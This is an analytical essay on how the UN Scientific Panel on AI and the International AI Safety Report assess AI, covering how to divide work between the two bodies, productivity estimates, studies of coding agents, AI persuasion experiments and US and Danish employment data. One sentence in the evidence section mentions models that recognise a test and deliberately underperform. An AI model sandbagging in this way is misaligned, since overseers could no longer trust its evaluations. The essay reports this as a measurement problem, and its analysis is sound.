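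The weak point is between the advisers and the staff, because an outside expert's correction only improves the report if someone on the staff understands it and agrees. The office's full studies often took more than a year, and some members of Congress complained that they arrived too late for the decisions they were meant to inform. The office also served only Congress. When Republicans took control of Congress and looked for savings in 1995, they stopped funding the office, and its staff dispersed.

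A small permanent staff would still help the UN Panel's unpaid members. Two staff economists and two people who have tested frontier models could have noticed that the economic chapter left out agents. They might be difficult to recruit, since AI companies can pay far more than the UN. Pouget and colleagues thought the expertise of the British institute that supports the Safety Report would be hard to replicate within the UN.

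The Panel's secretariat is in the UN's digital office, which has its own policy goals. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call for a clear firewall between that office and the Panel's scientific work. A larger secretariat would make the firewall more important, because staff would write more of the text.

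### The proposal for two bodies

In July 2024, before the UN Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on international AI assessment. Pouget and colleagues concluded from it that no single organisation could do everything governments wanted. Involving more countries slows a report down. Covering more topics makes it less coherent and gives governments more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research excludes much of the newest information, which companies hold.

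One proposal is to produce two reports. The UN would lead a broad report on AI's benefits and risks every few years. Governments would help to write it, as they do at the IPCC, because officials who take part are more likely to accept the result. Independent academics would write the other report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions, but the academics would have the final say on the answers.

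Many governments worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers, and may not support an assessment that covers only the dangers. This helps to explain why the UN report would be broad. For example, Ireland's representative on the first Safety Report's advisory panel dissented from the interim version, published in May 2024, because its tone was "excessively negative".

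The academics would pass their annual report to the UN, which could formally request it and agree in advance how to use it. The two bodies could also share advisers and send observers to each other's meetings. Pouget and colleagues warn that if the bodies become too close, a dispute at the UN could delay the academics' report, or officials might press them to align their findings. They also warn that if the UN relied on that report alone for advanced AI, countries that had no part in writing it might reject the UN's conclusions too.

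The annual report would also need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues found no ideal one. The OECD has long experience of yearly expert reports but only 38 members. The network of national AI safety institutes has the technical knowledge but represents few countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, is more inclusive but often depends on funding for single projects. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

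The bodies governments have set up since then differ from the proposal. The Safety Report fits the academics' half fairly well, though it still depends on Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, for its secretariat. The UN Panel has the breadth of the proposed UN report, but it has to publish every year, as the narrower academic report would. Governments also don't help to write its text. In this respect it is closer to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose model Pouget and colleagues thought less suitable for AI because radiation science changes slowly.

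### Working groups inside the UN

Robert Trager, a core contributor to the two-body proposal, later helped to design a UN panel that would include much of the specialist work. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded to an early draft of the General Assembly's resolution with a plan for four working groups:

- **Capabilities and risks:** what advanced AI can do, malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control.
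- **Impacts:** the economy and society, including labour markets, climate and privacy.
- **Accessibility:** how workers and governments can learn to use AI.
- **Sustainable development:** uses of AI that help countries meet the UN's development goals.

Each group would have 15 to 20 experts and report twice a year. A committee of another 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would provide a chair for each of the four groups and combine the groups' reports into one annual report. The draft would then go to a council of 40 member states. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority.

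Morse and colleagues wanted some committee members to be generalists who would combine the four groups' work. The UN Panel could benefit from such members. Their proposal would also put 60 to 80 specialists in the working groups, while the entire UN Panel has 40 people. And it would link the UN to the Safety Report, because Britain's AI institute would be vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks.

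Under the plan, the capabilities group would study agents and the impacts group would study jobs, but both would publish on the same six-month schedule. Labour economists might therefore be working from the capabilities group's previous report. The two groups wouldn't have to talk to each other before their reports reach the expert committee, and by then the labour chapter may rest on old assumptions about agents. Sending the capabilities report to the impacts group two months before the impacts report is due would fix most of this.

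The boundaries between groups would also cause some arguments, because the accessibility group would cover "the latest capabilities" and workforce training, which overlap with the work of the first two groups. Any fixed list of groups will have problems like this. IPBES, the biodiversity body, avoids some of them by forming and dissolving groups according to demand, but Pouget and colleagues report that this flexibility has made it somewhat less consistent.

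The General Assembly chose a simpler structure, with no council of states. But the Panel can form working groups, so it could adopt much of the 2025 design without another vote.

### What the Safety Report leaves to the UN Panel

The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope only partly to complement the UN Panel. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the team made the change after "extensive consultation" and argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for risks at the frontier, where uncertainty is high.

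The team took its dividing line from the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023. That declaration names misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks, and lists human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy among AI's broader impacts. Labour markets and human autonomy appear in neither list, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them. The Safety Report classes both as "systemic risks", separate from malicious use and malfunctions. Its section on autonomy is about seven pages, longer than the one on labour markets.

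This is sensible, since an agent that can do a week of office work affects employment as directly as one that can find software flaws affects security. But as a result, both bodies now report on jobs, and neither has a rule for which covers what.

Some of the subjects the Safety Report dropped now get little attention from either body. The Preliminary Report covers the environment reasonably well, and the Panel plans a separate brief on it. The same report has a few short passages on privacy and mentions copyright only in passing, once as something investors in computing infrastructure need clarity about and once in a list of laws that may have to adapt. A government that wants an international assessment of AI and copyright will find little in either report.

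### Disputes over priorities and duplication

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden find it unclear why the UN Panel's Preliminary Report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, while giving "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the Panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the Panel. The five critics include Dignum, who served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

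The description of the report is only partly fair. The executive summary's section on risks starts with child abuse material, deepfakes and harm to users' mental health, and covers catastrophic outcomes later. Five of the eight findings in chapter 2 are about unequal access, local conditions, the information people rely on, and human rights. But Tucker and colleagues have a point about discrimination. The Panel gives it only a few general sentences and includes no boxed case on biased decisions in hiring, lending or welfare, where AI systems have been used for years.

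Their complaint about method is stronger. The Preliminary Report says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it does not explain how the Panel decided what was pressing. The Panel could have listed its criteria, such as how many people a harm affects, how severe and reversible it is, and whether another assessment already covers it. Separate working groups would guarantee each subject some space, but whoever wrote the summary would still have to rank the subjects.

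The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, makes the more basic criticism that the Panel is "redundant" because it duplicates the work of UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. It also asks why the report spends so many pages justifying the Panel's existence. In the report's first chapter, the Panel argues that other expert assessments are limited by region, sector or lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate to regularly assess AI's state, capabilities and risks.

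That is a reasonable defence against the charge of overlap with UNESCO and the telecommunication union. Both work on AI, but neither has the Panel's task of regularly assessing the whole field. The overlap is larger in education and culture, where UNESCO has worked for decades. The Panel has rapporteurs from both agencies, which should at least make it less likely to repeat their work unknowingly.

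The Panel overlaps more seriously with the Safety Report, which the foundation doesn't mention. The Preliminary Report cites it at least seven times, including on loss of control, companies' safety tests and the evidence dilemma. The broad body therefore already draws on the specialist one, though only through citations. If the Panel openly relied on the Safety Report for those subjects and summarised it in two pages, it would have more room to cover discrimination and jobs. That would also partly answer Tucker and colleagues.

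### Choosing between one body and two

The best reason to have one body is consistency. The 2026 Safety Report says that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Preliminary Report, published five months later, has a chart on which the longest tasks take several hours. New models account for some of the difference. But METR's headline measure counts a task as within reach if the agent succeeds half the time, and "reliably" implies a higher success rate. One body could choose a single measure and explain it once.

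A single UN body also has a wider claim to legitimacy. All member states, including the many that have no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, can vote on its membership and question its co-chairs. Governments are more likely to accept a baseline from a body they helped create.

The case for two bodies is partly that specialists can work faster and in more depth. They can write eight pages on loss of control without waiting for colleagues to finish a chapter on agriculture. Two bodies can also protect technical findings from political disputes. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the Preliminary Report. A government that rejects this message, or that voted against the Panel, may dismiss the whole report, including its evidence on cyberattacks, but it could still use the same evidence from the Safety Report. The protection is only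 partial while Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, because a campaign against him would affect both.

On balance, two bodies seem better for now. Both already exist, and the Preliminary Report's treatment of agents suggests that merging them would not by itself produce consistent assumptions. Shared scenarios would help more with that. The Safety Report's team could write the parts of each scenario on capability, reliability and security, and the UN Panel could add the parts on adoption and institutions, with help from outside economists.

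The timing would be tight but possible. If the next Safety Report appears in February 2027, a year after the last one, the Panel will have about three months to use it before its own report is due in New York. The Panel had roughly that long to write its first report, so the two teams would have to agree on the scenarios before the end of 2026.

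## Reasoning from what AI systems can do to what happens in society

Shared scenarios would give engineers and economists the same assumptions about AI agents, but someone would still have to work out, step by step, how those agents would affect wages, schools or elections.

### The transmission chain

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes these steps in its Preliminary Report as a transmission chain: AI technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what is possible, and access, for instance through cloud services, determines who could use it. Adoption means building AI into everyday work and decisions, which takes skills, data and new procedures. High costs, uncertainty or resistance can delay it. Diffusion is AI's uneven spread across firms, sectors and countries, which shapes productivity and jobs in the economy as a whole.

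The Panel doesn't say which discipline should supply each link, but a reasonable division would be:

| Link | Who studies it | What they can measure | What assessors often have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Computer scientists, security researchers | Test scores, length of tasks that agents complete | Test results carry over to real work |
| Access | Infrastructure experts, economists, lawyers | Internet connections, computing power, prices | People who can reach a system can use it in their own language |
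| Adoption | Management researchers, specialists in health, education and other sectors | Surveys, usage logs | People who report using AI have changed how they work |
| Diffusion | Economists, sociologists, statisticians | Use by firm size, sector and country | Late adopters gain as much as early ones |
| Economic outcomes | Labour economists, macroeconomists | Output, employment, wages | AI caused the change |

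The technology link has the most data. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The Panel's headline figure for adoption is that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. That figure gives equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an accountant who has reorganised her whole job around AI. The evidence on diffusion comes mostly from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, which leaves out most of the world's workers.

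Studying how one link leads to the next is even harder. The Panel wants deeper research on when availability becomes effective use, and on when gains in single tasks add up to gains for an economy. The delay may be long, as it was with electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms spend time and money reorganising before their output rises, so productivity figures can stay weak even when a powerful technology is in use.

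The Panel concludes that weak effects today don't rule out large ones later. This is true, but assessors could use the same argument to explain away disappointing figures for decades. Those who rely on it should say what evidence would count against it, such as firms that reorganised around AI three years ago still producing no more than similar firms that didn't.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

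The chain describes how AI spreads through an economy. It doesn't say what kind of test would show whether a system helps or harms anyone. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three levels of evaluation for this purpose:

- Capability evaluation examines the technical system by itself, for example how often it produces false statements.
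- Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when particular people use the system for a particular purpose.
- Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions, the economy, society and the environment. Some of these, such as a loss of trust in public media, appear only when very many people use AI.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarizes a framework in which a capability test can give early warning of a harm but can't establish that the harm occurs. The framework's three levels of evaluation roughly match the links in the chain. Capability corresponds to technology, human interaction to adoption, and systemic impact to diffusion and outcomes. None corresponds to access, so researchers could evaluate a system at all three levels and still overlook the people who can't get it.

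The Panel describes an experiment that shows why results at different levels can differ. In 2025, researchers in Türkiye randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, or without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, the chatbot group did 48% better in practice and the tutoring group 127% better. But the chatbot group underperformed in a later assessment, which suggests they had learned less. The tutoring version reduced this problem.

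The experiment was an evaluation of human interaction, and it found opposite effects on practice and on learning. A capability test would only have shown that the model could solve the problems. Whether a generation of pupils ends up worse at mathematics is a question of systemic impact. It depends on which version schools buy, how teachers use it and whether exams change, none of which can be determined by an experiment with a thousand students.

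Results like these support the Panel's rule that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system. The rule is sensible, but one model can end up in thousands of deployed systems, from a bank's customer service to a clinic's triage app, and nobody can test them all. An assessment body could instead choose a few common deployments, such as a coding agent in a large firm or a health chatbot in a language with little training data, and report what evidence exists for each at all three levels.

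### Calculating an effect on productivity

Economists sometimes compress the whole chain into one multiplication. The best-known example is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who used a version of Hulten's theorem. It says that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14.4%:

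0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

The result is an increase in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu gave the yearly equivalent as 0.06% in Fortune (2024). The first version of the paper, from April 2024, had a slightly higher total of 0.71% (Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024).

These figures are out of date because they rest on experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants, done before companies could buy agents that work for hours by themselves. The method is still useful because it shows exactly which steps require technical judgement and which require social judgement.

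The 4.6% is the product of two numbers. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks, and assumed that firms would find about 23% of those worth automating within ten years. The 20% is a technical judgement, although it comes from ratings of job descriptions, not tests of AI at work. The 23% is a judgement about firms that depends on wages, the price of software and whether a business is large enough to justify the cost of setup.

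The 14.4% combines both kinds of judgement. It depends on how good the system is, but also on how skilled the workers are and how much of a firm's cost is labour. Here is what happens if the inputs change:

| Case | Tasks AI could do | Share worth automating | Share of the economy affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
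| AI can do twice as many tasks | 40% | 23% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Firms also automate half of those tasks | 40% | 50% | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Cost savings also double | 40% | 50% | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

The top row is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations. An engineer with new test results could justify moving from the first row to the second, where the gain is still little more than 1% in a decade. Justifying the larger increases requires evidence about what firms do.

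Other estimates are much higher. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. This isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate for productivity, because GDP also rises when firms invest more. MIT Sloan reports his estimate for US GDP as closer to 1%. If the ratio between his two estimates held, a 7% rise in GDP would need a productivity gain of about 4.6%. With cost savings of 14.4%, AI would then have to affect about a third of the economy instead of a twentieth. It is easier to judge whether a third is plausible than whether 7% is.

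Newer work is harder to compare. In the main text of the Preliminary Report, the Panel describes the forecasting exercise's median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity, but in a footnote it describes the same number as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. The forecasters expect about 20 times Acemoglu's yearly effect if the main text is right, but if the footnote is right, AI's part could be small, since productivity would grow somewhat without it. The Panel should correct this before anyone bases a policy on the figure.

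Acemoglu's method could produce an estimate that is too high or too low. He argued that 0.66% might be too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while later uses will involve tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure. The estimate could be too low because the calculation counts the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply but leaves out new products. Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, so it isn't suited to the full-automation scenario that the Panel cites, in which output rises roughly tenfold.

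A more immediate problem is that multiplying task shares by task savings assumes that a saving in one task remains when the product is finished, which may not be true.

### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to check this, because programmers' tools record each stage of their work. An early test, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), analysed three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that suggests code. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the uncertainty range is wide, from roughly 6% to 46%. The assistants in that study are now several generations old, and a completed task may still be many steps away from a product that customers use.

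Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, output changed as follows:

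| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Agents can write code quickly, but people still review it and decide when to release it.

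They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort that goes into reviewing and shipping it, and Y the finished output. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

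The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. As the amount of code grows without limit, the increase in output approaches 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but output has a ceiling with any weights. Better coding agents can't raise that ceiling unless they also take over some of the review.

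Some of the apparent losses may have other causes. AI may write longer code, which would inflate the first row of the table. A developer who finishes twice as much work could also publish the same number of releases, each of them larger. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and they didn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

However, their evidence from app marketplaces makes it harder to explain away the whole difference. Across the Apple, Google and Chrome stores and SourceForge, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

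Inside one company, adoption was slow even in very good conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm that paid for AI tools without usage limits. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level.

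Only part of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Under two stricter methods, the average effect was only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing over months of use, while the announcement itself changed little.

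The extra code also had to be reviewed, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues did not measure the value of the added code, and they consider the firm an unusually favourable case.

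Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found an even smaller effect on a larger scale. They estimate that AI writes 29% of the Python functions American programmers post on GitHub, and that this has raised online code contributions by 3.6%.

An economist who wants a figure for software in a calculation like Acemoglu's could therefore use 180%, 30% or something close to zero, depending on whether they count commits, releases or use. The last two are closer to what a productivity statistic tries to measure, so an engineer who reads only the 180% figure will expect far too much. But the app statistics alone may lead an economist to miss how quickly the tools are improving, since autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, compared with the 180% figure. It is unknown whether gains shrink as much between output and use in the wider economy, because software is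 the field where generative AI is most advanced.

### From changed opinions to an election

The final links must be different for politics, because the outcome is a vote. The early links are well studied. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the average condition, the models moved participants 9.4 points towards the position the models were told to argue for.

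Telling a model to provide a lot of information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The Panel repeats this percentage but omits the underlying numbers, a shift of 10.6 points instead of 8.3. A minister who reads "27%" could easily think that a quarter of voters changed their minds. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, were paid to prepare, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

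AI's advantage depended on the speed and length of its replies. It normally wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A messaging service that restricts long, rapid replies might remove much of AI's advantage over a skilled human. AI would still be much cheaper, and a campaign can't hire thousands of champion debaters.

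None of this is yet a finding about elections. To get from a changed opinion to a changed result, an assessor would need answers to at least seven more questions:

1. Can a campaign reach voters? Platforms verify accounts and may block automated ones.
2. Will voters keep talking? Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they talked for nine minutes on average. They had also signed up for a paid survey, unlike most voters.
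3. Does the effect last until polling day? In 2025, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the later experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.
4. Does a new opinion on one policy change a vote? Someone can come to agree with a party on rail fares and still dislike its leader.
5. Do the people who changed their minds turn out to vote?
6. What do other campaigns do? If they use equally persuasive AI, some of the effects may cancel out.
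7. Where do these voters live? In many electoral systems, extra votes in a safe seat don't change who wins.

Security researchers can help with questions about reach, and psychologists with how long opinions last. Most of the remaining questions are for political scientists, and the UN Panel appears to have none.

The missing answers matter more than a few extra points of persuasion. Take a constituency of 100,000 voters. If 5% of them talk to a campaign's chatbot and 2% of those change their vote because of it, the campaign gains 100 votes. If 20% talk to it and 10% of those change their vote, it gains 2,000. The persuasion experiments don't rule out either case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than the message's persuasiveness, so an assessor should probably look at reach first.

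Giving all campaigns access to the same AI wouldn't remove every danger, because the company that runs it could still decide which positions it will argue for. Rival campaigns might cancel each other out, but the company's choice would affect all of them.

The Panel skips some of these links. In its box on elections, it reports that a persuasion-optimised model shifted "opposition voters" by up to 25 percentage points, and it cites two sources. One appears to be the 2025 study, where the closest result is an estimated 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with a policy statement. People can disagree with a policy statement without being opposition voters. Other researchers have measured AI's effect on voter preferences directly, and the Panel would do better to report those results separately.

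In chapter 2, the Panel also says that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections. In a box in chapter 3, it more carefully acknowledges that experts disagree about whether recent cases amount to AI-enabled interference. In one of those cases, in Romania, test accounts had reportedly received several times more content for one presidential candidate than for a rival, though the platform disputed this. The Constitutional Court annulled the election, and no estimate of how many voters changed their minds would have predicted that ruling.

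### Influences that run backwards

The chain of reasoning in the Preliminary Report goes only from technology to outcomes in society, but money, law and people's habits also affect what the next AI systems can do.

Much of the money going into AI is spent long before anyone knows how AI affects productivity. The Panel reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has risen from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. Over the same period, the annualised revenue of leading AI companies rose from about $2 billion to more than $70 billion. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The supplier earns that money whether or not the code is useful. Weak economic results might therefore do little to slow AI development,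 at least while customers and investors remain optimistic.

AI companies also use AI to build AI. According to the Panel, they reportedly generate 75% of their new code with it, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The software studies are a reason for caution, because if AI companies have the same bottlenecks as other developers, writing most of their code with AI won't make research four times as fast. But they have more reason than other developers to automate the remaining steps.

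Governments influence AI systems too, sometimes without meaning to. The Panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. One possible reason is that state-controlled media end up in the training data, so a government's press policy may change the answers people in other countries get. Copyright and privacy laws also affect which data developers can use.

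Fear of harm can also lead developers to restrict access to a model before any harm occurs. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and other advanced systems found serious flaws in widely used software, and developers limited the most capable models to selected organisations. An economist who assumed that every firm could buy the newest model would have been wrong, and a cybersecurity expert could have explained why.

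People's skills may change more slowly. Code review helps developers learn from each other as well as find mistakes, so a company that automates most of it may later have fewer people who can tell when an agent is wrong. The deployed system would then become less safe even if the model stayed the same. The Panel could show this in its diagram with an arrow from adoption back to the skills it requires, and add arrows from revenue to technology and from law to access.

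## Weighing benchmarks, experiments, statistics and case reports together

The evidence on AI and its social effects ranges from test scores and payrolls to statutes and court rulings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents all of these together in its Preliminary Report, usually without indicating how much weight to give each.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

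The examples in this table come from the Preliminary Report.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | A model can do certain tasks under test conditions | People can rely on it at work | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Controlled trials | AI made a difference to the people in the trial | It would do the same elsewhere, or across an economy | A trial of AI-supported breast screening against standard double reading |
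| Payroll and register data | What happened to the jobs, hours and pay of very many people | Why it happened | US payroll records of young workers |
| Surveys | What people say they do, think or expect | What they do in practice | 74% of surveyed European secondary students expect AI to matter in their careers |
| Incident and court reports | A harm can happen, and often how | How common it is | A mother's testimony to the US Congress about her son's death |
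| Legal analysis | Which rules apply and how authorities read them | Whether anyone follows them | A study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities |
| Interviews and field studies | How people use a system and why it fails in one place | How many other places have the same problem | An evaluation of AI screening for diabetic eye disease in working clinics |

A benchmark score overstates a model's skill if the training data contained the answers, and understates it if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes both problems, yet it calls some older results on AI research tasks "a floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since. This reasoning holds only if the older scores reflected actual skill.

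Trials are the best way to find out whether AI caused an effect, but the result depends on what AI was compared with. The breast-screening trial compared using AI with having two radiologists read each scan. A hospital with one radiologist, or none, might gain more or less from AI than the trial found.

Payroll and register data cover far more people over longer periods than experiments do, but access to AI was not randomly assigned among those people. This is the main difficulty with the Panel's best-known economic example.

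### The US and Danish employment studies

According to the Panel, the contrast between the 15% relative fall among young Americans in AI-exposed jobs and the near-zero effects in Denmark suggests that institutions matter. Whether that is right depends on what each team of economists measured.

The US team has since updated its work in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), using records up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The sample consists of firms that appear in every month since January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The team sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over or speed up the work, then compares young workers in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

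Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110:

(110 − 89) / 110 = 0.19, or 19%

The new headline figure of 19% is a gap that only partly reflects lost jobs. About one in nine of these jobs disappeared, mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

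The 19% isn't comparable with earlier headline figures either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 13% in August 2025 and 16% that November. Both numbers came from regressions that allowed for shocks to whole firms, such as a lost contract. By the simpler measure they now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months. The Panel cites the 2025 paper for its "roughly 15%", which is probably one of the regression results, rounded.

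Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers on their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official registers of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and journalism. Chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the study could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

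| | US study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | Surveys of about 25,000 workers, linked to national registers |
| Period | January 2021 to June 2026 | Surveys in late 2023 and late 2024 |
| Who counts as affected by AI | Everyone in an exposed occupation, whether or not they use AI | Workers who use chatbots, or whose employers encourage them to |
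| Comparison group | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations | Workers in exposed occupations without chatbots or encouragement |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and recorded hours |
| Main result | A 19% gap at ages 22 to 25, none for experienced workers | No significant effect in any occupation |

These studies differ in much more than country. The Danish result averages over workers in 11 occupations. A similar average in the US would also show no dramatic effect, because employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. Both results could therefore be true of the same country.

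The outcomes differ too. If AI mainly reduces hiring, most of the people it affects are applicants who never got a job, and a survey of workers can't reach them. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces, which might reveal a drop in hiring, but the Panel doesn't say whether that comparison could detect one among the youngest workers.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can also miss an effect on both groups. If every firm hires fewer graduates because managers expect AI to do the work soon, users and non-users lose equally and the comparison shows no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this problem in studies that compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Their own design has the opposite weakness, since anything else that hurt desk jobs after 2022 will look like an effect of AI.

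The studies also cover different periods. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before most companies could buy agents that work alone for hours, while the American gap kept widening until mid-2026.

The Panel also doesn't say which institutions it has in mind. Strict dismissal laws are unlikely to be among them, because Danish employers can lay people off fairly easily and the state supports those who lose their jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in both the US and the UK. Britain's employment law is quite different from America's, so this is weak evidence against the institutional explanation. But the same researchers date the effects from 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing the whole effect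 to AI.

Economists could test the Panel's reading by repeating the US calculation in Denmark. Danish registers cover the whole population, so economists could use them to count 22- to 25-year-olds in the same groups of occupations from November 2022 onwards. If a similar gap appeared, institutions would not be the explanation, but if none did, the Panel would have to explain a real difference between the countries.

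Until someone does this, the Panel should report the two results separately and say that they measure different things. It should also describe the Danish result consistently. Chapter 2 describes near-zero effects on "employment, hours or wages", while the economic chapter calls them "macroeconomic effects on hours, wages or hiring". Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces, so "macroeconomic" is wrong.

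### Rival explanations for the American gap

Brookings, a US think tank, describes several prominent studies that, like the ADP one, compare occupations' exposure to AI with recent employment data. This design shows that employment and exposure are correlated, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

The best-known alternative explanation is interest rates, which economists at Google blamed soon after the first version of the US study came out, according to Fortune (2026). Technology firms hired heavily when borrowing was cheap and cut back when it wasn't, and many exposed jobs are in technology. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked.

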